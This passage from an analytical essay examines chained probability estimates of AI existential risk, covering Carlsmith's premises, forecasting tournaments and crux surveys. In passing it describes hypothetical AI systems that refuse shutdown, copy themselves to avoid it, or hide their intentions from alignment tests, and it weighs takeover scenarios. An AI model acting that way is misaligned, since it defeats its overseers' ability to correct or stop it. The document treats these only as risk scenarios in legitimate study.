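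Experts 4 and 9 also account for the difference between the group's averages. Across all 18 forecasters, the mean total is 2.6% and the mean product is 1.6%. Without those two, the mean total is 1.7% and the mean product is 1.8%.

Expert 10 answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the answers. Multiplying averaged steps can give a lower result than averaging the two products, but with these numbers it would be lower by a factor of about six at most. The stated total is about 20 times the product, so averaging can explain only part of the gap.

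Non-expert 1 had a much smaller gap. The steps multiply to 2.8% and the stated total is 5%, a difference of 0.6 in log-odds. The higher total could be a correction for the multiple-stage fallacy, or it could be anchoring, since 5% is Carlsmith's own total. Non-expert 6 lowered a product of 16% to a total of 12%. Non-expert 10 gave a total of "20% or around 0%". A total around 0% would leave almost no gap, while 20% would be some 90,000 times the product. The 20% matches this forecaster's answer for premise 6, so it may be another case of an answer to one question appearing under the next.

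### Whether these forecasters avoided extreme probabilities

Yudkowsky argues that products come out low partly because people hesitate to give probabilities near 100%. The superforecasters hesitated less than the earlier reviewers. Of their 103 definite answers to the first five premises, 11 were 95% or higher, compared with two of 50 for the reviewers. Non-expert 6 gave 100% to both premise 3 and premise 4.

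The forecasters also gave some very low answers, with nine of the 103 at 1% or less. Most of the small products come from one or two such answers, usually at premises 4 and 5. Someone who answered 50% at every step would reach 1.6%, eight times the median product in the first round. So most of these forecasters would probably have reached a higher product if they had been more reluctant to give extreme answers.

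Failure to update on earlier steps is therefore the more likely source of any downward bias. In May 2023, the median forecast for disempowerment was 5%, assuming misaligned systems had already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster who did not fully take that assumption into account would give too low a number. But a forecaster who did, and who expected most such damage to come from accidents that people could contain, would also give a number that looks low to someone with Carlsmith's views. Readers cannot tell from the probabilities alone which case applies.

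### A separate estimate of 2.4 percent

The supplementary questions were about AGI and did not use Carlsmith's chain. In May, the median forecasts were a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, the median forecast was a 6% chance that loss of control over it would drive humanity extinct, or drastically curtail its potential, by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%.

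This two-step estimate is more than eleven times the six-step product. A bias that grows with the number of steps would produce such a gap, but so would the difference between the events being estimated. The two-step estimate allows another 130 years for the catastrophe, and it doesn't require strong incentives, a trillion dollars of earlier damage or any other particular route. But it leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070 and systems that become dangerous without being AGI.

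The later deadline matters a lot because the forecasters expected AGI to come late. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, and 28 of those 40 percentage points fall after 2043. If AGI arrived in that period, it would have less than 27 years to cause a catastrophe before 2070, and another 130 years before the later deadline.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every catastrophe in Carlsmith's chain involves AGI. If the risk by 2070 is 1%, later catastrophes or other routes must account for 1.4 of the 2.4 percentage points. If it is 0.2%, they must account for 2.2 points, over 90% of the total. The forecasters could consistently have believed either. The 2.4% is also a product of two medians, so it has the same weakness as the six-step figure, on a smaller scale.

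The forecasters gave 80% for APS systems by 2070 but only 40% for AGI by the same year. Two differences in wording help explain the gap. An APS system need not be general, so one with superhuman skill at persuasion or military strategy could qualify even if it were poor at most other work. Carlsmith's first premise is also only that such systems will become possible and affordable to build, whereas the AGI question is whether AGI will exist.

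Carlsmith accepted that the two answers were technically compatible, but he left open whether these differences justified such a large gap. The choice between 40% and 80% affects the totals less than premise 5 does. Giving APS systems 40%, the same as AGI, would have halved the six-step product to 0.1%, and giving AGI 80% would have doubled the two-step estimate to 4.8%.

Superforecasters now expect AGI sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can handle at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists, and a median year of 2047 if that happens. Together these figures imply roughly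 a 40% chance by 2047. Good Judgment's forecasters had given a 40% chance by 2070, although the two definitions of AGI differ. If the chance by 2070 rose to 60% and the 6% conditional risk stayed the same, the two-step estimate would be 3.6%.

### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only a little

By the time the results came out in October 2023, Carlsmith put the risk above 10%. He lowered his confidence only somewhat, because the forecasters' written arguments had not moved him much. He was unsure how far to trust their numbers without arguments he found persuasive, particularly on long-term questions, where they had less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

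He acknowledged that he could not ignore the result altogether. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him less worried. But an expected result should change his estimate less than a surprising one, and he thought he would have predicted lower numbers. Suppose he had put the risk at 10% and the chance of lower numbers at 80%. If lower numbers would reduce his estimate to 9%, similar or higher numbers would have to raise it to 14%, because 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.

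Others have since disagreed about how much weight to give superforecasters on AI risk. Critics point out that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, and one former employee of a forecasting platform found that many had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk. A defender replied that a forecast like this one draws on technology, regulation and the spread of new products, and that nobody has a proven record across all three. Carlsmith suspected that good forecasters' greatest advantage might be in judging how much weight each consideration deserves. That skill is hard to convey in a written argument, so a reader who finds the reviews unpersuasive has less reason to dismiss the numbers than it may seem.

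He objected to deferring on premise 6 because whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is, in his view, substantially a question of philosophy and ethics, and a record of predicting events gives nobody special authority on it. Garfinkel's answers in *Alignment report reviewer questions* show what disagreement on this question might involve. Garfinkel imagined an AI that cares about human welfare and inequality but refuses to be shut down, much like a benign dictator who won't leave office. He also considered that humans in control might mistreat AI systems or create ones that suffer, in which case losing control by accident might be morally better.

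Garfinkel wasn't sure rule by a benign AI would count as disempowerment. Carlsmith was inclined to say it wouldn't, as long as people could still direct large resources as they wished. Forecasters who answered 10% and 99% for premise 6 may therefore have been imagining different outcomes, or valuing the same outcome differently, without disagreeing about what AI systems will do.

However, differences over ethics do not explain most of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters'. Replacing their 40% for premise 6 with his 95% raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%, a tenth of his 2021 figure.

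## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: which forecasts can be chained

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, while Good Judgment's forecasters were working through Carlsmith's premises. The tournament's 169 participants, a larger group than Good Judgment's, forecast the arrival of advanced AI, an AI catastrophe and human extinction from AI as separate questions. Chaining these forecasts requires conditional probabilities, but the institute didn't ask for any about AI extinction until a survey after the tournament.

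### Participants and rewards

The tournament had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on the climate. Rose Hadshar and the institute, who wrote up the AI risk forecasts, report 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. They probably swapped the labels, because they also report AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

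*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament to estimate the danger of biological catastrophes, describes a four-stage process that began with participants forecasting alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. After that, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate.

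Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters for accuracy. For questions about years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, with the highest scores going to those who predicted the others best. The institute also gave prizes for good written explanations. Neither incentive gave participants a direct reason to check that their answers to different questions were consistent.

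People who scored well on this measure tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median forecast of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Hadshar and the institute warn against drawing strong conclusions from this pattern. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

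### Extinction given catastrophe

For AI, the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world population below 5,000. These are the medians, with the extinction figure divided by the catastrophe figure:

| By | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio | AI experts: catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
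| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Extinction by 2100 would require a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of people within a five-year period. If no more than 10% died in any such period, about 1.5 billion of the 8 billion people alive in 2022 would remain in 2100, even without births. So for a consistent forecaster, the probability of extinction equals the probability of catastrophe times the probability of extinction given catastrophe. This product omits no routes to extinction, which is true of few other pairs of questions in this subject.

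But the institute didn't ask for the conditional probability. The 18% is 0.38% divided by 2.13%, so multiplying it by 2.13% must return 0.38%. If superforecasters had answered the conditional question separately and said 5%, the product would have been 0.11% and the gap 1.27 in log-odds. If they had said 40%, the gap would have been −0.81. The published figures are compatible with either answer. By contrast, Carlsmith himself supplied the probabilities of his last two premises, which together give a 38% chance that a trillion dollars of damage leads to existential catastrophe.

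The 18% may also not be what a typical superforecaster believed, because it is one median divided by another. The same calculation gives about 5% among the top fifth at reciprocal scoring.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive don't complete the chain either. Participants forecast when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and Hadshar's companion post on AI timelines gives the median probability of this happening by 2100 as 74.8% among superforecasters and 87% among AI experts. If every AI catastrophe requires AGI, dividing the catastrophe medians by these figures gives a chance of catastrophe given AGI of 2.8% for superforecasters and 14% for AI experts. These results again come from division, and they combine medians from different groups, since at most 32 superforecasters and only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question.

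The tournament contains no true staged estimate, though some participants may have made one privately. One participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's method with their own numbers, but said he would need to check his notes. If he is right, some of the tournament's direct forecasts were calculated by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps.

### Conditional questions after the tournament

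Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute sent participants a follow-up survey that did include conditional questions. It asked for the probability of AGI by 2070, and for the probability of human extinction by 2100 assuming AGI had arrived by then. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world to a comparable degree. A second pair of questions replaced AGI with explosive growth, meaning a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual record by more than 15%.

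| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Product | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| Explosive growth by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2100, given explosive growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Product | 0.04% | 0.45% |
| Direct forecast of AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |

The direct forecasts are tournament answers from people who also took the survey. In log-odds, they exceed the AGI products by 0.55 for superforecasters and 0.52 for experts, and the explosive growth products by 1.78 for superforecasters and 1.51 for experts.

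Two steps are too few for the multiple-stage fallacy to have much effect, and the AGI gaps are easy to explain. AI could also cause extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives after 2070, or without ever meeting this demanding definition of AGI. Both groups could plausibly hold the views that would make their numbers consistent. Superforecasters would need to put the risk in worlds without AGI by 2070 at 0.11%, about a ninth of their figure for worlds with it, and experts would need to put it at 1%, a sixth of theirs.

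The survey asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from all causes was 1%, the same as their later median assuming AGI by 2070. If they took the survey question literally, these forecasts imply that the arrival of AGI adds nothing to the risk. Most respondents probably took the question to be about AI, but Hadshar and the institute rely on that reading when they conclude that superforecasters more than quadruple their extinction forecast once they assume AGI. Respondents also had no incentive for accuracy this time and didn't discuss their answers.

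### Looking for gaps in the follow-up studies

Two later projects by the institute collected conditional forecasts on a much larger scale. Both looked for cruxes, events whose occurrence would change people's estimates of AI risk. If E is the catastrophe and C is a crux, a consistent person's answers satisfy

P(E) = P(C) × P(E|C) + P(not C) × P(E|not C)

This is a better test than a product alone because the second term covers every case in which the crux doesn't happen. If a person gave all four numbers separately, a mismatch would mean that their forecasts were inconsistent.

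For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were domain experts concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

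For each crux, participants gave P(E), P(C) and P(E|C), where E is the catastrophe and C is the crux. The researchers then calculated P(E|not C) as the value that satisfies P(E) = P(C) × P(E|C) + P(not C) × P(E|not C). In one of their illustrations, a concerned participant puts the catastrophe at 25%, the crux at 20%, and the catastrophe given the crux at 6.2%. P(E|not C) must then be 29.7%, so 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% equals 25% by construction.

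An inconsistency is visible only when the formula gives an impossible number. If P(C) × P(E|C) is larger than P(E), for example, the probability of E in worlds where the crux fails comes out negative. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people who gave such answers to revise them, but six of 647 sets were still impossible or went unrevised. They dropped those six and seven more that implied probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, which they considered mistakes. They thought a 2% failure rate was normal for competent people making a few honest errors.

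However, the check is one-sided and misses the kind of inconsistency at issue in this debate. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 20%, a crux at 50%, and catastrophe given the crux at 5%. The crux accounts for only 2.5 of the 20 percentage points, so the other 17.5 must come from worlds where the crux fails, which implies a 35% risk in those worlds. These answers pass the check even if the person never thought the risk without the crux was that high. An overall judgment that is too low for its parts fails as soon as the implied risk without the crux is negative, but one that is too high fails only if that implied risk exceeds 100%.

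The cruxes don't work as steps in a chain either. One was whether a group that tests AI models would find by the end of 2030 that the models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A concerned participant put this at 6% and said that such a finding would lower the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 3%, because they thought developers would only dare to run such a test openly if the system was aligned. Multiplying 6% by 3% gives a 0.18% chance of catastrophe by this route, which is consistent with the overall 60% because nearly all of that risk lies on other routes.

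Explosive growth divided people in the same way. Among all 22 participants, ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no difference. The question counted only output under human control, so some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. One concerned participant gave explosive growth a 52% chance and put the risk at 1% if it happened and 19.8% if it didn't. This helps explain the large gaps in the earlier survey, where including explosive growth as a step in the multiplication may have left out the scenarios that worried some experts most.

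The study's best evidence is one participant's explanation for changing a forecast. This sceptic had put the risk at 0.2%, then answered a series of questions based on Carlsmith's and got a product about a hundred times smaller, a gap of 4.6 in log-odds. The sceptic noted that the two end points were not phrased identically but seemed to have the same intent, and blamed the gap on having been "hedging up" in the direct forecast, because the future was so uncertain and because of a dislike of forecasting 0%. The sceptic then halved the direct forecast to 0.1%, which was still about fifty times the product.

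This sceptic lowered the direct forecast, whereas Kokotajlo had raised his product because he distrusted multiplication. The sceptic's reason is plausible at such low probabilities, since few people have any feeling for the difference between 0.1% and 0.001%. Another sceptic described revising the number of zeros in a forecast "with frankly very little in the way of logic", and a third lowered a forecast from 1.5% to 1% to match calculations made for another question. These examples don't show that the sceptics' steps were right, and the concerned participants mentioned no such calculation when explaining their changes.

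In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help in forecasting. A reader replied that the concerned group's own summary of its position began by saying that many things have to go right for humanity to avoid extinction, an argument Soares had already made.

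In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find cruxes about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and said how their view of the risk would change if it did or did not happen. The researchers wanted to find informative questions. The interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting sites.

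McCaslin and colleagues' diagram of the experts' views can't serve as a consistency test, because averaging can make perfectly consistent people appear inconsistent. Since the experts had answered different questions, the researchers took the group's average extinction risk, 17%, and multiplied it by the average factor by which each event would raise or lower an expert's estimate. For example, two experts might both put the risk at 17%. One gives an event a 10% chance and says it would multiply the risk by 5.5, so its absence would halve the risk. The other gives the event a 90% chance and says it would multiply the risk by 1.1, so its absence would cut the risk to a tenth. On average, the event has a 50% chance, its occurrence multiplies the risk by 3.3, and its absence multiplies it by 0.3. These averages imply a risk of 17% × (0.5 × 3.3 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 31%, nearly twice what either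 expert believes.

### Totals and sums of causes

The tournament does allow a comparison by addition, because superforecasters forecast extinction from particular causes and, as a separate question, from all causes. By 2100, their medians were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons, 0.012% for biological causes and 0.0043% for natural disasters. These add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for the total, a gap of 0.76 in log-odds. For catastrophes that kill over 10% of humanity, the causes add up to 7.98% and the total is 9.05%, a gap of only 0.14.

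The mismatch is larger for earlier dates. The forecast for total extinction risk by 2050 is 0.3%, while the forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons and natural disasters add up to 0.04%. The institute has no figure for biological risks for that year, but adding the entire 2100 figure would raise the sum only to 0.05%.

Some of the difference may be risk from causes that nobody listed, including combinations such as a war followed by a famine. Some may come from the reluctance to forecast numbers near zero that the sceptic described, which would affect the total as well as its parts. Taking medians could also produce the difference on its own. If three people each put 1% on a different cause and 0% on the other two, each person's total is 1%, but the median for each cause is zero.

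The medians of a group's forecasts can add up to well under 100%, even when the forecasts cover every possible outcome. In an outcomes survey from the adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues divided the possible results of AI by 2100 into eleven mutually exclusive categories, from extinction to a world where people thrive. A consistent person's answers would add up to 100%, but the concerned group's medians add up to 91.5% and the sceptics' to 78%.

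The same survey asked directly for the chance that one of the six worst outcomes would happen by 2100. The sceptics' median was 7.6%, almost exactly the sum of their medians for the six. The concerned group's median was 35%, while their medians for the six summed to 23.5%, a gap of 0.56 in log-odds. Concerned people may overestimate the danger when they judge it as a whole, but the gap could also come from summing medians. The sum of the sceptics' medians for the full list of outcomes is 22 points too low, so the concerned group's sum could easily be 11 points too low here, and the sceptics' close match may be luck.

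### Thin engagement and borrowed numbers

Several participants later said that the tournament had involved less careful thought than its design suggests. One, whom the organisers counted as a superforecaster though he doubted he was one, said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. A person in that group believed that humanity couldn't face such a catastrophe unless God decided to end the world. Another participant saw people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which breaks the same rule as the Linda answers. A superforecaster complained that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and would have preferred to focus on a few central ones, such as when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly AGI would go from human to superhuman ability.

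These are recollections from people who chose to comment, and others found the later discussions good. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual too. Medians limit the effect of a few absurd answers, but they don't show how many people broke the simplest rules of consistency.

The background material may also have influenced the forecasts. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. A participant who put extinction at 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's estimate as the pessimistic extreme and were reluctant to go above them. The experts' median of 3% isn't close enough to the listed figures to prove this, but the institute's own experiment with the public found that a question's format could change answers enormously. Anyone who started from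 Carlsmith's 5% gave an overall judgment that depended partly on his multiplication.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and discussed the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

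| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' average was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%. Rapid improvement in language models led to all four results, so they are not independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four.

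Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

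The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whether the sceptics or the worried are better judges of extinction risk. They do show that good forecasters can make direct estimates about AI that are far too low without multiplying any probabilities, so avoiding the multiple-stage fallacy doesn't make a low overall estimate reliable.

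AI systems' test scores and Olympiad medals suggest that the superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070 was too low, but correcting that alone has a limited effect. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction given AGI at 1%, so even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2070, the product would be 1%, below the experts' 1.2%. The experts' product is about nine times the superforecasters'. Their higher probability of AGI accounts for a factor of only 1.5, and the other factor of six comes from their higher estimate of the risk once AGI exists. An earlier arrival might raise that conditional risk too, since it leaves more time before 2100, and superforecasters tripled their figure to 3% when the survey extended the deadline to 2200. But test scores and Olympiad medals are weak evidence about whether an AI able to replace human workers would kill everyone.

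## Estimates that multiply the chances that each way of surviving fails

The tournament's forecasters gave direct judgments with almost no steps behind them. For two other estimates, the authors published every step but no separate overall judgment. They list things that could save humanity, estimate how likely each is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, and multiply those probabilities.

Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger whom Harms accused of the multiple-stage fallacy, made one estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne made the other estimate in *AI Survival Stories*.

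### The blogger's 2.6 percent

| What could save humanity | Chance it works | Chance it fails | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| After a near miss, people shut the AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI can't kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

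The exact product is 2.592%. The estimate has no end date, and the blogger told Harms that he was thinking of superintelligence arriving at any time until the very distant future.

He originally put the chance of the last failure at 70%, which gives a total of 2.3%, but raised that chance after learning that an AI model could probably run on an ordinary PC. In his discussion of near misses, he called the chance of a shutdown roughly a coin flip, not 60%. Using 50% would make the total 3.2%. Making every step ten percentage points more pessimistic gives 7.2%, and making every step ten points more optimistic gives 0.7%.

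The blogger gave no other figure for this risk, so there is no gap to measure. He did consider whether his model might be wrong, and asked whether he could be confident at odds of ten to one that the researcher Carl Shulman's 20% was unreasonable. He noted that doubts of this kind raise a low estimate. In his example, a person who puts the risk at 1% comes to think there is a 2% chance that the right figure is 30% and an 8% chance that it is zero. The estimate rises to 1.5%, even though zero is the likelier of the two alternatives. If he had averaged his own 2.6% with Shulman's 20%, weighting them ten to one, he would have reached 4.2%, which is 0.49 higher in log-odds.

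He made no such adjustment. He argued that taking an outside view of each step would still leave him near his own figure. He also argued that deferring to worried people would have served him badly on earlier existential risks, and that those people seemed to hold unusual views on several questions at once. But he wrote that he didn't find an estimate nearer 30% totally insane.

He separately put the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, in the near future, at "maybe about 8%". If the two kinds of catastrophe don't overlap, his total for AI is 10.6%. That is 1.5 higher in log-odds than his 2.6% for misalignment, but the difference comes from counting more kinds of catastrophe and is not evidence of bias. He multiplied five steps to get the 2.6% and guessed the 8% directly. Because these estimates are for different events, we can't tell from them whether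 a direct guess for misalignment would have been higher than 2.6%.

### Did each step take the earlier failures into account?

The blogger defended his claim that he had conditioned each step on the earlier failures by contrasting his case with Silver's forecast about Trump. He argued that Trump, once past the first three stages, was very likely to pass the rest, whereas misaligned AI agents would be far from certain to kill everyone even if they had given no warning.

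His reasons for the individual numbers only partly support this defence. The third step assumes that ordinary training has failed to align the AI, but his reasons for optimism there include training it in many environments and steering its drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour developers want. Harms objected that these are the same methods the step assumes have failed. Other reasons fit the assumption better, such as using weaker AI systems for alignment research or reading a model's internal workings.

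Harms had criticised the second step as if it relied only on training with human feedback. After a reader objected, he conceded that the blogger probably meant ordinary alignment methods in general. This broader reading strengthens the blogger's case at the second step but weakens it at the third, because the more methods the second step includes, the fewer are left to try after it fails.

The blogger gave both steps a 70% chance of success. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with each set of methods failing 10% of the time, or hard, with each failing 50% of the time. Beforehand, each set has a 30% chance of failing. Once the first has failed, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that the second also fails rises to 43%. Using that figure at the third step would raise the total from 2.6% to 3.7%. The blogger could reply that more sophisticated methods start with better odds,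 so his 30% already accounts for the first failure. He didn't say what chance of failure he would have given them if he weren't assuming the first set had failed.

The fourth step overlaps with the third in a similar way. He listed catching an AI in a staged test and discovering its plans by examining its internal workings among the warnings that might lead to a shutdown, but he had also relied on both techniques at the third step. Counting them again isn't necessarily a mistake, because they could still reveal a problem that nobody knows how to fix. But they are less likely to give a warning if alignment failed because the AI had learned to hide its intentions.

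At the last step, the blogger suggested that an AI might need experiments it couldn't run discreetly. But that step assumes people have already failed to stop the AI, so Harms asked why having to run the experiments openly would be an obstacle. This objection affects the total less, because even a 100% chance of failure at the last step would raise it only to 3.2%.

Suppose these objections are partly right, and the probabilities of the last three failures should be 50%, 50% and 90% instead of 30%, 40% and 80%. The total would then be 6.1%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that incomplete conditioning could easily have made the blogger's estimate too low by a factor of two or more. It would take much larger changes to bring his estimate close to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

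### Moderate numbers and a low total

The blogger pointed out that if things have a 90% chance of going wrong at each of five stages, the chance that all five go wrong is only 59%. If the chance at each stage is 80%, the total is about 33%. He meant this as an argument against near-certainty, and it has some force as one. Anyone who accepts the five stages and expects catastrophe with 90% probability must think the chance of failure at each stage averages about 98%.

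Harms distrusts the method because of the same arithmetic. Five answers of 50% multiply to 3.1%, close to the blogger's 2.6%. The blogger's answers ranged from 30% to 90%, so he wasn't answering 50% each time, but his total is about what an undecided person would have reached.

Harms would replace the five stages with two: humanity might not build superintelligence, and if it does, things might still be fine. He would also have preferred a single step for alignment. The blogger's two steps leave a 9% chance that every alignment method fails, so a merged step would need a 91% chance of success to give the same total risk. Someone asked directly for the chance that alignment succeeds might hesitate to say 91%. An answer of 80% would make the total risk 5.8%.

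This could mean that splitting the question had hidden the blogger's confidence in alignment, or that the merged question makes him too cautious. Harms thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5%, assuming superintelligence is built, is overconfident or uninformed. The blogger's steps imply 2.9% on that assumption.

Harms then used the one-in-three calculation to challenge the step about near misses. He argued that for a shutdown to save humanity, the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these has an 80% chance, all five happen only about a third of the time, so he thought the blogger's 60% was far too high. Replacing 60% with a third raises the total to 4.4%.

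But this is also a staged estimate, and it may be too low for the same reasons Harms gave against the blogger's estimate. People who have noticed the danger and united against it are more likely to win, and those who win are more likely to impose a ban. The fifth condition is also stricter than the wording Harms and the blogger had agreed on, under which a ban only has to slow development until somebody solves alignment.

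The blogger and Harms disagreed more substantially about how governments would react. The blogger expected a disaster worse than Chernobyl to lead to a ban, as Chernobyl had turned countries against nuclear power. Harms noted that the world still has nuclear plants and is building more. After an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon, he expected governments to close civilian AI projects and spend heavily on their own.

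### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues divide the ways humanity might survive into four. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into such AI. If neither happens, the AI systems' goals may keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would do so (oversight).

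They look ahead a few thousand years. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of humans' ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count AI having political control over people who otherwise live freely. A technical plateau has to rule out both rogue AI and terrorists using AI, so their total includes some of the risk the blogger counted in his separate 8%.

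They compare the calculation to four coin tosses with differently weighted coins. Humanity survives if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, someone tosses the second, and so on. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. Cappelen and colleagues work through five imaginary people, whose chances for each story assume that the earlier ones have failed:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
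|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story, but by a factor of 6,561 on destruction. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%. They report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75 multiplied by itself four times is 0.316. (Five failures at 75% would give 24%.)

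They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that anyone who disagrees needs strong confidence in particular survival stories. In their example, someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the risk below 5%, that person must give alignment and oversight together at least 75%. Two plateaus at 55% each are enough for about 80%, and alignment and oversight at 50% each are enough for 75%. A person who gives all four stories 53% ends up just below a 5% risk. Since moderate confidence in each story is enough to get below 5%, the case for a higher risk rests on their specific objections to each story, such as the difficulty of enforcing a worldwide ban.

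Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no reason to favour one layer of protection over another should put the risk higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another. A simple calculation shows that the estimate depends heavily on what having no preference means. Giving each layer a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones fail produces the 6.25%. But that makes a technical plateau eight times as likely to save humanity as oversight, which matters only if the other three layers fail. Treating the five final outcomes (four kinds of survival and one of destruction) as equally likely gives 20%. Grossi adds that any estimate also suffers from uncertainty about which options and possible outcomes exist.

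Cappelen and colleagues write that humanity's prospects depend partly on whether the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the same problem for technical safety measures. Three measures that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together only 0.1% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but 10% of the time if they all fail because of the same weakness. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer in both cases because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, the multiplication rule doesn't assume independence. When the weakness is shared, the estimator has to give the first measure a 10% chance of failing and each later measure a 100% chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed. An estimator who is reluctant to give figures near 100% will greatly underestimate the risk.

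### Upper and lower bounds

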